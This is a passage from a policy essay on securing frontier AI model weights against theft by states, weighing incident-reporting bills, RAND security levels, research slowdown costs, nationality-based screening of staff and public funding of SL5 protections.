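Governments could also require labs to report security incidents. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill that two American senators introduced in September. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that had either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that had. They would have to report actual or suspected espionage, theft and other serious incidents, and give notice within 72 hours of any that posed an acute national security risk. The bill is not law. If Congress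 passed it, the Pentagon could compare incidents across several suppliers and notice a campaign that each supplier had mistaken for bad luck.

### The order of work

RAND generally advises a lab to finish the measures at one security level before spending heavily on the next, because the cost rises steeply. It makes an exception for a lab that needs to climb several levels within a few years, which should start the slowest higher-level measures in parallel with the basic ones. This advice and the break-even points give the following order.

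| When | Measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete at once | Fewer copies of the weights; fewer people with access; interfaces that resist copying; tests by outside attackers; an insider-threat programme | Fairly cheap, and useful against criminals too |
| Start now, in parallel | Chip security features; isolated buildings; trusted suppliers; legal arrangements for vetting staff | The work takes longer than any warning is likely to allow |
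| Prepare now, impose when a sign appears | Limits on travel, remote work and communication; constant supervision near the weights; no interactive coding there | Expensive every month, but fairly quick to switch on |

Most of the measures to complete at once come from a list that RAND published in May 2024. RAND said that labs could put everything on it in place within a year, but that none of it was in wide use. The list also included confidential computing, which isolates data inside a chip while the chip processes it. That now looks slower to put in place, because Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet used it at the scale of frontier training. It therefore belongs with the work to start now.

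Holding back the most restrictive rules makes sense only if the lab can impose them quickly. The group behind the draft SL5 standard wants labs to be able to do so within six months. In the worked example, six months without the protections would add $96 million to the expected loss before the danger date. If the restrictions cost $333 million a month, delaying them by even one month saves more than that. For a model that could do $100 billion of harm, the same calculation gives an added expected loss of $4.8 billion, which is about the cost of 14 months of restrictions, so a lab with a dangerous model has much less reason to wait.

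Nevo makes a similar argument for the country as a whole. He wants the American government to develop SL5 tools now, without necessarily deploying them all, to gain what he calls "optionality". He also suggests small pilot data centres that could run finished models for government clients. If a lab discovered, after training a model, that the model badly needed protection, these centres could also shelter it in an emergency. A shared shelter would cost much less than one for each lab, but it would not protect a model during training.

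### Lost research speed

The strictest rules, such as the limits on travel and communication that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect at the highest levels, could slow research considerably. If the aim is to keep a lead over the thief, the lost speed and the risk of theft can both be measured in months of progress:

largest slowdown worth accepting = reduction in the monthly chance of theft × months of lead lost in a theft

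If a theft would shorten the lab's lead by four months and the rules cut the monthly chance of theft by 0.8 percentage points, the largest slowdown worth accepting is 3.2%. A rule that made researchers 10% slower would lose more lead than it protected. If the thief would keep access for two years and shorten the lead by 24 months, a slowdown of up to 19% would be worth accepting.

This supports strict rules against long-term intruders but not against someone who steals a single released model. It also suggests that labs should spend more on finding intruders, because an intruder found after two months instead of two years does much less damage, and searching need not slow research.

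The calculation leaves out domestic competition. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to American rivals as well as to the thief, so it may refuse a rule that would benefit the country if everyone followed it. The calculation also treats speed as good, but people who think AI is advancing too fast would count part of the slowdown as a benefit.

RAND suggests that better-designed restricted interfaces could ease the dispute over how many people need access to the weights. A lab can remove direct access with less disruption if it builds these interfaces first.

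### Foreign-born staff

Fear of spies can easily turn into suspicion of immigrants. Humans First, an American advocacy group, has called foreign nationals at AI companies a possible security threat. When OpenAI tightened its security in 2024 and 2025, Babel reported concern about growing xenophobia in American technology companies, which employ many skilled workers of Asian origin.

American AI research depends heavily on these workers. Researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States, compared with 37% for Americans, according to the think tank MacroPolo, as cited by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Three years earlier the shares were 27% and 31%. The newer figures appear to be from 2022, so they may be out of date. They also cover top researchers across the country, although Antena 3 applies the share to lab employees.

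Screening by nationality would be a very poor way to find spies. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 380 of them from China, and two of those 380 are spies. Excluding everyone from China would remove both spies and 378 innocent people, more than a third of the research staff. The next spy could have another nationality. Klaus Fuchs was a German who spied for the Soviet Union, and an intelligence service that knows a lab distrusts one nationality will recruit from another.

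Exclusion could also leak the secrets it was meant to protect, because some of the researchers a lab drives out would take what they know to its foreign competitors. If 38 of the 380 left and half of them joined Chinese developers, 19 people would carry the lab's methods to China without any spying.

It would be fairer and more effective to base the rules on access, so that everyone who can reach the weights goes through the same checks and works under the same two-person rule, whatever their nationality. This would not remove the problem, because an ordinary background check is harder to complete for someone who grew up abroad, and some people have relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. Nevo proposes screening by public agencies that balances security against fast hiring, and says this may require changes to employment law. Any such law should give rejected researchers a way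 to appeal and other work at the lab in the meantime. Otherwise, immigrants will bear most of the burden of efforts to avoid screening mistakes.

### Attackers who switch routes

An attacker who finds one route blocked can try another, so a security measure often helps less than it seems to. For example, a state might have a 5% chance of success through hacking, 3% through a supplier and 2% through an employee, and use only the best route. If the lab blocked all hacking, the state would turn to the supplier, and its chance of success would fall only from 5% to 3%.

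The break-even formula should therefore use the reduction that remains after the attacker switches. If switching halved the reduction in the worked example, from 0.8 points to 0.4, the break-even early loss would double to $2.5 billion, and the danger-based schedule would be cheaper.

Jeffrey, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, cites the F-35 fighter as a real example. Its intellectual property cost more than $50 billion, and the American government had strong reasons to protect it. Chinese hackers still stole many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure companies in the project and using that access to reach others.

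Defences are still worth improving when a state can switch between methods of attack, but several need to improve together. A hacker abroad can try repeatedly at little risk, while a recruited employee can go to prison and may confess. If a lab forces a state to use people instead of software, each attempt becomes slower and more dangerous for the state, even if the chance of success stays the same. The argument is weaker for algorithmic insights, because a hidden recorder or a talkative employee can expose them even if the lab has spent heavily on a secure data centre.

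### Who should pay

If an early theft would mostly hurt the company, the company should normally pay to prevent it. But part of the loss may fall on the rest of the country. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

If the company in the worked example would bear $0.8 billion of the $2 billion early loss and the rest of the national economy would bear $1.2 billion, the protections are worth $6.4 million a month to the company and $9.6 million to everyone else. They cost $10 million a month, so the company would not buy them, although the country as a whole would gain. The government could get the company to buy them by paying $3.6 million of the monthly cost. It should not subsidize measures that the company would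 have bought anyway.

A legal requirement would achieve the same result without public money. It would also stop careful labs from losing ground to careless American ones, a problem Nevo calls a race to the bottom. But foreign competitors would not have to comply, and large companies can absorb the cost of strict rules much more easily than small ones. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches and expect government-enforced standards to give the most security and impose the greatest burden. They think such standards may be justified if AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm. The case for a legal requirement is therefore weaker during the early period, when the main loss is economic.

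Some politicians dispute that the early loss is only economic. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill in October 2026 that would have a federal agency develop voluntary standards against distillation. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, he said each month in which America stops its adversaries from stealing its progress is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". If he is right, early protection benefits public safety even when the stolen model is harmless. But if the leading labs use the extra time to build stronger models sooner, the public gains little safety.

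The case for public money is much stronger at SL5. Jeffrey thought commercial incentives might lead a company to reach SL3 or perhaps SL4, but not SL5. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests that the government should own them and run them in partnership with companies. No single lab could justify that expense to its shareholders, and several labs could share the data centres. Tests by government hackers who know the methods of foreign intelligence services are another good use of public money, because labs cannot buy equivalent tests from private firms.

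For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields which improvements mattered most. The respondents ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, ahead of any technical defence. Only a government can credibly threaten another government, and deterrence would protect every lab without slowing its research. But deterrence works only if the government can identify who was responsible, and spies have little to fear if nobody discovers them.

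In the same study, Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and governments, and the group discloses that Irregular could profit from these recommendations. A government that pays for early hardening should therefore get its list of what to buy from people who don't sell those protections.
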